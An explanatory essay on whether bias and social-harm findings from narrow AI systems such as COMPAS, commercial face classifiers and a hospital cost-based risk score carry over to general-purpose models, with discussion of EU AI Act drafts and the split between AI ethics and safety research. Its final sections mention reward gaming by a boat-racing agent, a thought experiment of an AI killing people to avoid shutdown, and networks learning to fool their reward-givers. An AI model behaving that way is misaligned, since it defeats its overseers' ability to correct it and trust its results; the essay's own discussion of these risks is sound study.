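# Whether harms found in narrow AI systems also tell us about advanced general AI

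## Narrow systems, general systems and what it means for a finding to transfer

Much of what researchers know about bias and social harm from artificial intelligence comes from software that does one job, such as scoring defendants, recognising faces or sorting job applications. The AI systems that now draw the most attention do many jobs, and it is unclear how far findings about single-purpose software hold for them. In a well-known example, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that commercial programs that classify people in photographs as men or women made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Such a program takes in a face and returns one of two labels. A system like ChatGPT or Claude can write a job reference, plan a week's work and, given access to a web browser, carry out part of the plan, so it is unclear what, if anything, we can conclude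 about it from the result on faces.

The answer depends on how general the second system is, and on which part of the result one hopes to carry over.

### Generality comes in degrees

A narrow system is an AI system built and used for one defined task, such as predicting whether a borrower will default. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses a slightly wider definition that allows "a few very similar tasks"; its examples include playing chess and ranking search results. A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, are the main example. An advanced general system matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work and can carry out long tasks by itself.

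That last description overlaps with "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, a term with no agreed threshold. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions. One requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires outperforming the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A system could meet the first and fall far short of the second.

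The boundary between narrow and general systems is also unclear. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models like it to several other problems in biology. But few people would call it general in the way a chatbot is.

For this reason some researchers have replaced the pair "narrow" and "general" with a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes the disagreement. Morris and colleagues graded a system's performance on several levels but divided breadth into only two categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected that breadth also has degrees, and proposed levels from G.0 to G.5. A system at G.1 masters one task and cannot transfer its skill even to a closely related one. At G.2 it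 handles a family of similar tasks, at G.3 several quite different domains, at G.4 most human cognitive domains, and at G.5 all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the Go-playing program AlphaGo at G.1, where a face classifier would also belong. They put a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy separately from generality. The Waymo car is narrower than either chatbot but more autonomous than both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is as broad as ChatGPT-3.5 but can carry out longer sequences of actions without direct supervision. An AI system that uses tools to act over many steps is called an agent, and developers can turn a general-purpose model into one by adding software around it. "More advanced" can therefore mean broader, more skilled or more independent, and a finding about bias might still hold after one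 of these changes but not after another.

The degree of generality can also be expressed as a score. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted tests of human intelligence to ten equally weighted abilities, with 100% representing a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models have since been superseded, so the totals are of less lasting interest than the unevenness across abilities. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google, proposes another taxonomy of cognitive abilities for this kind of measurement.

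The strongest AI systems of late 2026 work on major open problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

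Results like these show depth, but depth alone does not make a system general, since AlphaGo also outplayed the best humans at Go. Claude ranks higher on breadth because people also use it to write, program and operate other software. The strongest systems can fairly be placed at G.3, and there is a good case for G.4. It is harder to judge from the proof how much they can do unaided, because a mathematician was working with the system.

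### Two older cases, two kinds of harm

Researchers commonly divide the social harms of AI into two kinds. Allocative harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, loans, care or liberty unfairly. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. The two best-known studies of narrow systems illustrate both kinds, and they describe products as they were about a decade ago.

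COMPAS is risk-scoring software that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software rates their likelihood of reoffending from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, officials used the score mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared two years of these scores with whether the defendants reoffended in the following two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) as medium or high risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants.

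Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it sorted black and white defendants correctly at roughly the same rate. ProPublica answered that the test looks very different to the people it wrongly marks as future criminals. Both sides calculated correctly but used different fairness metrics, which are formulas that define when a system treats groups equally. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later showed that a data-processing error had raised the apparent rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the rates of wrongful high-risk and low-risk ratings, so the contrast that made the study famous stands. The harm at issue is allocative because the score helps decide who goes free before trial.

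*Gender Shades* found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of the faces in two collections that researchers were then using as standard tests. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on the skin-type labels. In the spring of 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates were as follows:

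| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall, the three products were right between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time, and a buyer who saw only those figures would not have known about the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper, which might have explained it, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, where quality was consistent and skin tone varied. They found much the same pattern. They could not establish the cause, and none of the companies disclosed its training data. They suggested only that darker skin might go along with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in that data.

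A program that labels a woman as a man misrecognises her, which is a representational harm. Facial analysis can also affect a person's liberty, as when police use face recognition to pick out a suspect. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that a confident misidentification could lead to a wrongful accusation. The kind of harm depends on the use as well as the software. This hardly complicates matters for a product with one use, but it does for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses.

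### Five things that could transfer

A finding transfers when what holds for one kind of system also holds for another. The result on faces is really a bundle of findings, and at least five parts of it could transfer to a model that writes, plans and acts:

- the kind of harm, if the model also misdescribes darker-skinned women, perhaps in a caption or a story where the classifier did it with a label;
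- the cause, if its developers also trained it on material in which such women seldom appear;
- the size and direction, if it also errs on about a third of darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men, or at least leans the same way;
- the test that detects it, if an auditor can expose the fault by assembling a balanced set of portraits and counting mistakes group by group;
- the remedy, if more varied training data and published error rates for each group would narrow the gap there too.

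Some of these can transfer when others do not. The table shows a finding that failed to transfer even between products that do the same task. IBM's classifier erred on 12.0% of darker-skinned men and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, while Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Someone who had studied only IBM's product would have correctly predicted that Face++ would do worst on darker-skinned women, but would have predicted the wrong direction for the gap between the two groups of men. Buolamwini and Gebru left it to further work to determine whether the gaps would persist in other tasks that involve images of people.

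A person might accept that the cause carries over to a language model, because unbalanced data is common, but decline to guess how large the resulting bias is or whom it disfavours. Another might accept that the kind of harm carries over but reject the test, because counting errors requires a right answer for each item. The auditors could supply one for every portrait, although they noted that two labels do not capture the complexities of gender. A letter of recommendation has no right answer, so the portrait method would not detect that one candidate's letter was colder than another's.

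The remedy may not transfer to general-purpose models. Engineers can rebalance a collection of faces by adding faces, but these models learn from billions or trillions of examples, as Bengio and colleagues describe, and developers then reshape their behaviour in further rounds of training. Someone could fully agree about where a bias came from and still think the practical fix lies in those later rounds.

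### Two gaps

One kind of transfer is from single-purpose systems to the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers can test claims about it because both kinds of system exist. They can show a current model the same 1,270 portraits, or give it the files of the Broward County defendants, and compare its errors with those of the older systems.

Such tests have limits. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. They also report that models can now tell a test from actual deployment more often. The 2026 edition of their report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition covered, so evidence on the evaluation gap for bias has to come from more specialised studies. Such evidence exists, and a confident claim about today's models can turn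 out to be wrong.

The other gap is between today's models and more advanced ones, which nobody can audit yet. Conclusions about them have to be inferred, either from a trend across successive models or from an explanation of what causes a harm and a reason to expect that cause to persist. Both can be good reasons, but they support a weaker conclusion than a measurement does. For example, a bias that carried over from face classifiers to chatbots might disappear in the next generation. Biases that disappeared might also return once models act for long stretches without supervision.

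The border between the gaps moves as developers release new systems. When GPT-4 was the strongest model available, any statement about bias in a system of GPT-5's ability was a forecast until GPT-5 came out and researchers could check it. Researchers will be able to check forecasts about more advanced systems in the same way, though possibly after those systems are already in wide use.

There are three main positions on these questions. The first is that harms carry over from narrow to general systems because both share the same causes, which lie in the data, developers' choices and the institutions that use the results. The second is that advanced systems bring harms that cannot be seen in narrow systems, because those harms arise from abilities that narrow systems lack. The third is that nobody can assess general systems the way they assess narrow ones, because the usual tests require a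 defined task and a general system has none.

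## Why studies of bias and social harm keep to narrow systems

When ProPublica examined COMPAS in 2016, and when Buolamwini and Gebru tested face classifiers a year later, companies and courts used narrow systems almost exclusively. General-purpose models did not yet exist, so nobody could measure their bias. But setting general AI aside was also a deliberate choice, which government advisers, professional societies and ethicists defended in print. Some of their reasons no longer apply, and others were reasons to study existing systems, whether narrow or general.

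### How authors set general AI aside

The best-known statement comes from *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council. The council's Committee on Technology concluded that worries about a future superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with most private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and thought the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The committee thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address the privacy, security and safety problems already visible, while funding some research on longer-term capabilities.

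The committee assumed that experience with present systems would help with later ones. In a footnote, it also warned against inferring a much broader range of abilities from a machine's success at one task. The two views are compatible if regulators' experience carries over to later systems even though a program's skill does not carry over to other tasks. But the committee offered no evidence that the experience would carry over.

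Professional societies had given the White House similar advice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with superintelligent AI, reprinted a selection of the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that successes on narrowly structured problems, such as AlphaGo's, had given people a false impression of general, transferable intelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. He worried more that people who overrated AI would use it carelessly where it did not work, a concern that applies to chatbots as much as to risk scores.

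Hanssen and Nichele (2019), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, argued for discussing narrow AI separately from AGI. They called narrow systems "weak AI" and included in that category all AI "today and in the near future". They argued that debates about AGI relied on speculation and hype, and that worst-case scenarios could turn the public against useful applications and overshadow questions about governing software already in use. They added that there was no scientific theory of how to give a machine common sense.

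Hanssen and Nichele defined weak AI as a machine that learns to solve a specific task, and AGI as one that can learn and perform any intellectual task. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT fit neither definition. In 2019, readers could follow their advice by setting aside AGI, which was then a distant hypothetical. Readers today would first have to decide whether the most widely used AI systems count as weak AI or AGI.

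### Documented harm, a defined task and someone to blame

One reason to study narrow systems, and a better one than a forecast about general systems, is that their harms have already happened to identifiable people. For example, journalists can read the court files of defendants whom COMPAS wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. This is a good reason to study any system that people already use. It favoured narrow systems when only those were in use, but it now applies to general-purpose models too.

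A defined task also lets researchers calculate an error rate. As the National Science and Technology Council explains, a practitioner divides past data into a set for training the model and a set for testing it. The test set shows how often the trained model is right. This works well for loan default, because each past borrower either repaid or did not, but badly for a model that drafts letters. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have argued that engineers cannot properly test a system without a defined task. However, an auditor can give a general-purpose model a defined task, such as rating the same loan applicants, and count its errors. It is difficult to choose tasks that represent everything else the model does.

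Responsibility is also easier to assign for narrow software. Northpointe sold COMPAS and the county used it, so critics knew whom to question. Hanssen and Nichele wanted restrictions at the level of the application, because the same method can be used in very different domains with very different data. They compared AI to office software, since society regulates lawyers rather than the word processor they use. This comparison is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because one company may train the model, a second build a hiring product on it, and a third use the product to reject applicants. Only the employer knows who was rejected, and it depends on the first company to retrain the model. All three still bear some responsibility, but an investigator who looks only at the employer may miss a fault that hundreds of other employers share.

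### How European law divided the problem

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose, so software for hiring, lending or policing counted as high-risk. Under a law like that, the most useful evidence about bias concerns one system used for one purpose. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the Act they adopted in 2024 places the heaviest of these duties on models that pose "systemic risk".

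The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

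Independent experts drafted the Code to set out what developers of these models should do, and its treatment of discrimination changed between drafts. The first draft, of November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as one of six systemic risks. The second, of 19 December 2024, kept it as one of five risks that every signatory had to assess, alongside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of human oversight. It gave two examples of how the harm could arise. Organisations might use models widely in high-stakes automated decisions, or developers might build many products on a biased model and so spread its discriminatory patterns. The second example assumes a form of the bias transfer hypothesis, the claim that a pretrained model's biases reappear in the tasks to which people adapt it.

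The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) by BEUC, a European consumer organisation. The signatories of *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter hosted by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objected that the drafters had moved risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of voluntary measures. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes the drafters' legal reasoning for limiting the duty to risks that arise strictly from high-impact capabilities, because recital 110 of the Act acknowledges international approaches that count harmful bias and discrimination as risks. CDT also argued that advanced models would amplify old risks through their scale.

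The Act's wording supports both sides of the dispute over whether a familiar kind of harm counts as a new risk when it occurs on a new scale. A crude hiring program can discriminate, so discrimination is not specific to advanced capabilities. But a model that underlies thousands of products can repeat the same error in all of them, and the Act's definition includes both reach and fundamental rights.

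The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the narrower list. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the list, though signatories must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A hiring product built on a general-purpose model still falls under the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses. European law therefore deals with discrimination mainly through rules on particular uses of a model, much as the 2021 proposal would have done.

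### The objection that the future is unknowable

Some researchers who study only present systems argue that nobody can say anything useful about future ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote a well-known version of this argument from a 2015 *Wired* article, in which the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, since "we've never set foot on the planet". Prunkl and Whittlestone read this as doubt that anyone can work on the problem productively yet, a doubt someone could share while still expecting advanced AI to arrive.

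The comparison was stronger in 2015 than it is now. In the covering letter to the 2016 White House report, John Holdren and Megan Smith called it very unlikely that machines would match human intelligence across the board within 20 years. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, complained that officials had likened AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Half of the 20 years have passed, and general-purpose models now write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Researchers can study those models directly, so Ng's objection no longer applies to them. It still has some force against claims about future systems. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, for instance, critically re-examined two 2025 works that predict superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within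 a decade.

The philosopher Seth Lazar replied to this kind of objection in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He conceded that people are bad at predicting complex social change. Earlier writers had expected the internet to trap everyone in echo chambers and targeted advertising to control people, but the effects proved much more complicated. He proposed that researchers instead make conditional claims about which features of a plausible system would make particular harms or benefits more likely, given the institutions that exist now. For example, he argued that if large technology platforms deploy AI agents that act on people's behalf, this will tend to concentrate power further in those companies, whatever else happens.

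Lazar thinks such work is most worthwhile when a technology is advancing fast, discoveries can reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can still influence the design. He limits it to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know about AI and society today. He thinks it is probably a bad strategy beyond that horizon. He suspects that even transformative AI lies within it, because companies will probably build it from systems resembling current ones and release it into a society much like today's. Someone who expects a sharp break in either the technology or the society can accept Lazar's method without agreeing that transformative AI lies within the horizon.

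Lazar's main precedent is the study of bias itself. He argues that discriminatory machine learning has done less damage than its early critics might reasonably have feared, because researchers exposed the problem, proposed remedies and opposed the worst uses before they became common. If he is right, a field that is supposed to deal only in documented harms succeeded partly by forecasting. But he gives no figures for the harm people feared or the harm that occurred, and slow adoption could also explain a difference. The example shows that researchers can foresee a kind of harm and its cause, but it is weaker evidence that their warnings prevented it.

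### Whether talk of future risk crowds out present harm

A related objection is that speculation about catastrophe takes attention away from people whom AI is harming now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, but accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

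Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom). Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

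Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the third, the rise was smaller and was not statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Every group in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

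In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered the rated seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. The three experiments are fairly good evidence that brief exposure to alarming news does not make the public less concerned about bias.

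Survey findings are much weaker evidence about institutions than about individuals. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, but a funder with a fixed budget has to choose, as does a committee deciding which risks to put on a mandatory list. The Code of Practice shows how one risk can be dropped and another kept, since its mandatory list no longer includes discrimination but still includes loss of control. This does not establish distraction, because the drafters had a separate legal reason in the words "specific to". Lazar considers distraction an empirical question that can't be settled from first principles, and it remains open for funding and regulation.

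### What "near-term" runs together

Researchers often call this a disagreement between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that the two labels mix four separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. The table lists these dimensions, and its last column applies them to a present-day language model that screens job applications.

| Dimension | "Near-term" | "Long-term" | A language model that screens job applications |
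|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced systems | Current, though far more general than COMPAS |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further in the future | Rejections now, and perhaps lasting inequality |
| Certainty | Relatively well understood | Uncertain or speculative | Partly measured |
| Extremity | Effects of any size | Especially large effects | Potentially large, if many employers use the same model |

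The hiring model is near-term in its capabilities but could be long-term in its impacts and their extremity, so neither label fits it fully. Prunkl and Whittlestone make a similar point about older systems. They ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality, and warn that researchers may neglect such questions if they assume only advanced AI has long-term consequences.

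The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. The real disagreement was about how important and how tractable the problem was. Some definitions also mix different criteria. One that Prunkl and Whittlestone cite defines near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is, so an issue can fit both definitions or neither.

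"Narrow" and "near-term" once referred to roughly the same systems, which may be why few people noticed the difference. The terms no longer overlap so closely because of general-purpose models, which a study limited to present-day AI has to include but a study limited to single-task AI leaves out.

### Two research fields that seldom meet

Different groups of researchers study the two sets of concerns. AI ethics, in the sense used here, deals mainly with fairness, accountability and present social harm, and AI safety with reliability, control and catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often members of the two fields write papers together. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. By their keyword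 count, 2,874 of these were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and only 609 about both.

Roytburg and Miller report that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties join people from the same field. They also found that chains of up to five co-authorship ties connected 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were assigned at random.

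The 83.1% figure probably overstates the split between safety and ethics. By the same keyword count, 51% of these repeat authors had mixed records, yet the figure is consistent with the separate ones for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if each author is counted in just one field. The calculation therefore seems either to leave out authors with mixed records or to assign each of them to one field. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connection between the fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was 52.9% in networks with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration would occur without any divide.

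Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. It placed 95.4% of the papers in the "disengagement" category, with low scores on both. Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side with little discussion, 59 properly combined them and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other side, and 75% of them never mentioned the other field, compared with 60% of safety papers.

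These numbers also call for some caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper could also score low because its topic, say image noise, gave no occasion to discuss ethics. When they checked a sample by hand, their own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements, but by then their scores were no longer an independent check.

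The papers' vocabulary fits the history of the two fields. Words such as "injustice" and "facial recognition" appear almost only in the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" almost only in the safety papers. The fields overlap on explaining how models work, poor benchmarks and weak governance, and most directly on whose values an AI system should follow. Neither study sorts papers by whether they cover narrow or general systems, so neither can show how much research on bias still concerns single-task software. Together, the studies show that experts on discrimination seldom write papers with experts on advanced models.

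Roytburg and Miller believe the split extends to policy, and they fault international reports on AI safety for largely neglecting bias. They cite the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but their criticism better fits the 2026 edition, which dropped the subject to focus on frontier risks. The European Code had made a similar cut a year earlier. Ethicists once left general systems out of their work because those systems did not exist yet. General systems are now here, but the most prominent documents about them tend to omit discrimination because weaker systems can also cause it.

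## The view that harms carry over because their causes do

People who hold this view accept that a chatbot is very different from a risk score. They argue that the harm done by risk scores had less to do with the software than with how people built and used it, and that companies build and use advanced systems in much the same way. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The documented harms of AI come largely from four causes: skewed training data, objectives that stand in for what the developer really wants, opacity, and hasty deployment.
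2. These causes will still operate when companies build and release advanced general systems.
3. Similar causes produce similar harms unless something intervenes.
4. So advanced systems will do similar harm, and perhaps more of it, because more people will rely on them for more things.

Brauner and Chan (2023) made a version of this argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article in *TIME* magazine. They had helped organise a public statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and critics had complained that it distracted from present harms. Brauner and Chan replied that extinction risk and present harms share root causes. One is that developers do not know how to make AI systems behave exactly as intended, and another is competition combined with weak accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles for efficiency,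 and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, which pushed them into poverty. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users.

Hasty deployment has already caused harm in both a narrow system, the Dutch one, and a general one, Bing. But the Dutch system pushed people into poverty, while Bing insulted its users. This difference suggests that the weak step in the argument is the one from similar causes to similar harms.

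### A score that predicted cost instead of need

The best evidence for the argument comes from American health care. Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to identify the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they were above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

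Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

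The developer had left race out of the inputs. The problem was that the software predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year, which the developer used as a stand-in for need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, as well as patients' mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

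The score showed little racial bias as a prediction of cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

To isolate the effect of that choice, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

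| Target the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look reasonable by the usual performance measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a new target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

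Doctors had corrected very little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. The difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

Few studies of bias can identify a cause this firmly. Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest a cause for face classifiers' errors, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, outputs and objective. Even so, Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the published study named neither the product nor its developer, and that eight of the top US health insurers declined to comment.

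### The same mistake in a system that acts

Engineers often train agents with a reward, a number that goes up when the agent does something they want. The reward usually stands in for something harder to measure, as cost stood in for need.

The health-care software ranked patients by their expected costs, a measurable stand-in for their health needs, so it treated people unfairly wherever two patients had the same needs but different costs. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health". An agent favours the actions it expects to score highest on a stand-in for what its developer wants, so it does damage wherever the highest-scoring action serves the developer's goal poorly. In both cases, training improves results on the stand-in but does not close the gap between the stand-in and the goal.

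Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this mechanism is distinct from other sources of algorithmic bias, harder to detect, and relevant to many sectors besides health. Their title plays on a 1975 essay by Steven Kerr about organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another. Organisations were making this mistake before machine learning, which is some reason to expect it to outlast current AI systems.

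The best-known example involving an agent is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. As Kasirzadeh (2024) describes it in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the system might kill people to stop them switching it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips. Real examples are much less dramatic. In 2016 OpenAI reported on a program that it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, cite the report as an example of a misspecified reward.

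### How far empirical findings generalise

A health score and a boat-racing program share a pattern, but that does not show the pattern will hold for systems nobody has built. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, gives a more general reason to expect such patterns to last. He thinks AI systems will change in kind as they grow, but argues that empirical findings often still hold after such changes.

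One case Steinhardt cites is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a neural network misreads it. Researchers discovered these in 2013. Since then, developers have begun to pretrain networks on huge general datasets, and networks can now learn a task from a few examples. Yet as far as he knew, every neural network was still vulnerable, and the main partial remedy was still to train networks on altered inputs.

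In his example of data efficiency, by contrast, people could have predicted a new ability from an old finding. Around 2016, papers showed that pretrained networks needed less data to learn a new task, and that more and better pretraining reduced the amount further. Anyone who extrapolated this trend would have predicted that networks would eventually learn from very few examples, which is what happened.

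He also draws on biology. The phage group, which helped found molecular biology, studied viruses that infect bacteria because they were the simplest system available. Some biologists doubted that anything so simple could tell them much about complex organisms. The group's work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which became the foundation of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod later studied the bacterium *E. coli* to work out how genes are regulated. The essentials are the same in humans, though the details differ and a person has about 30 trillion cells rather than one.

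Steinhardt makes this conditional on researchers working out which generalisation is right and then asking what might stop it from holding. For the health-care study, "AI underrates the needs of Black patients" would be a poor choice because it depends on who receives less care in a particular country. A better one is "a system trained on a stand-in for a goal inherits the differences between the two". That could still fail if developers found a way to measure the goal directly, or if a system understood what they meant and acted on that instead of the stand-in.

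Steinhardt thinks the latter is fairly likely. He believes neural networks tend to generalise sensibly, so "do what people want" should be one of the few natural ways for a network to generalise from its training, along with "fool the people who give the rewards". He expects that a little extra information would steer a network towards the first, and hopes that tools for inspecting its internal workings could supply that information. So someone could accept his case for generalisation and still be more hopeful about advanced systems than Brauner and Chan are.

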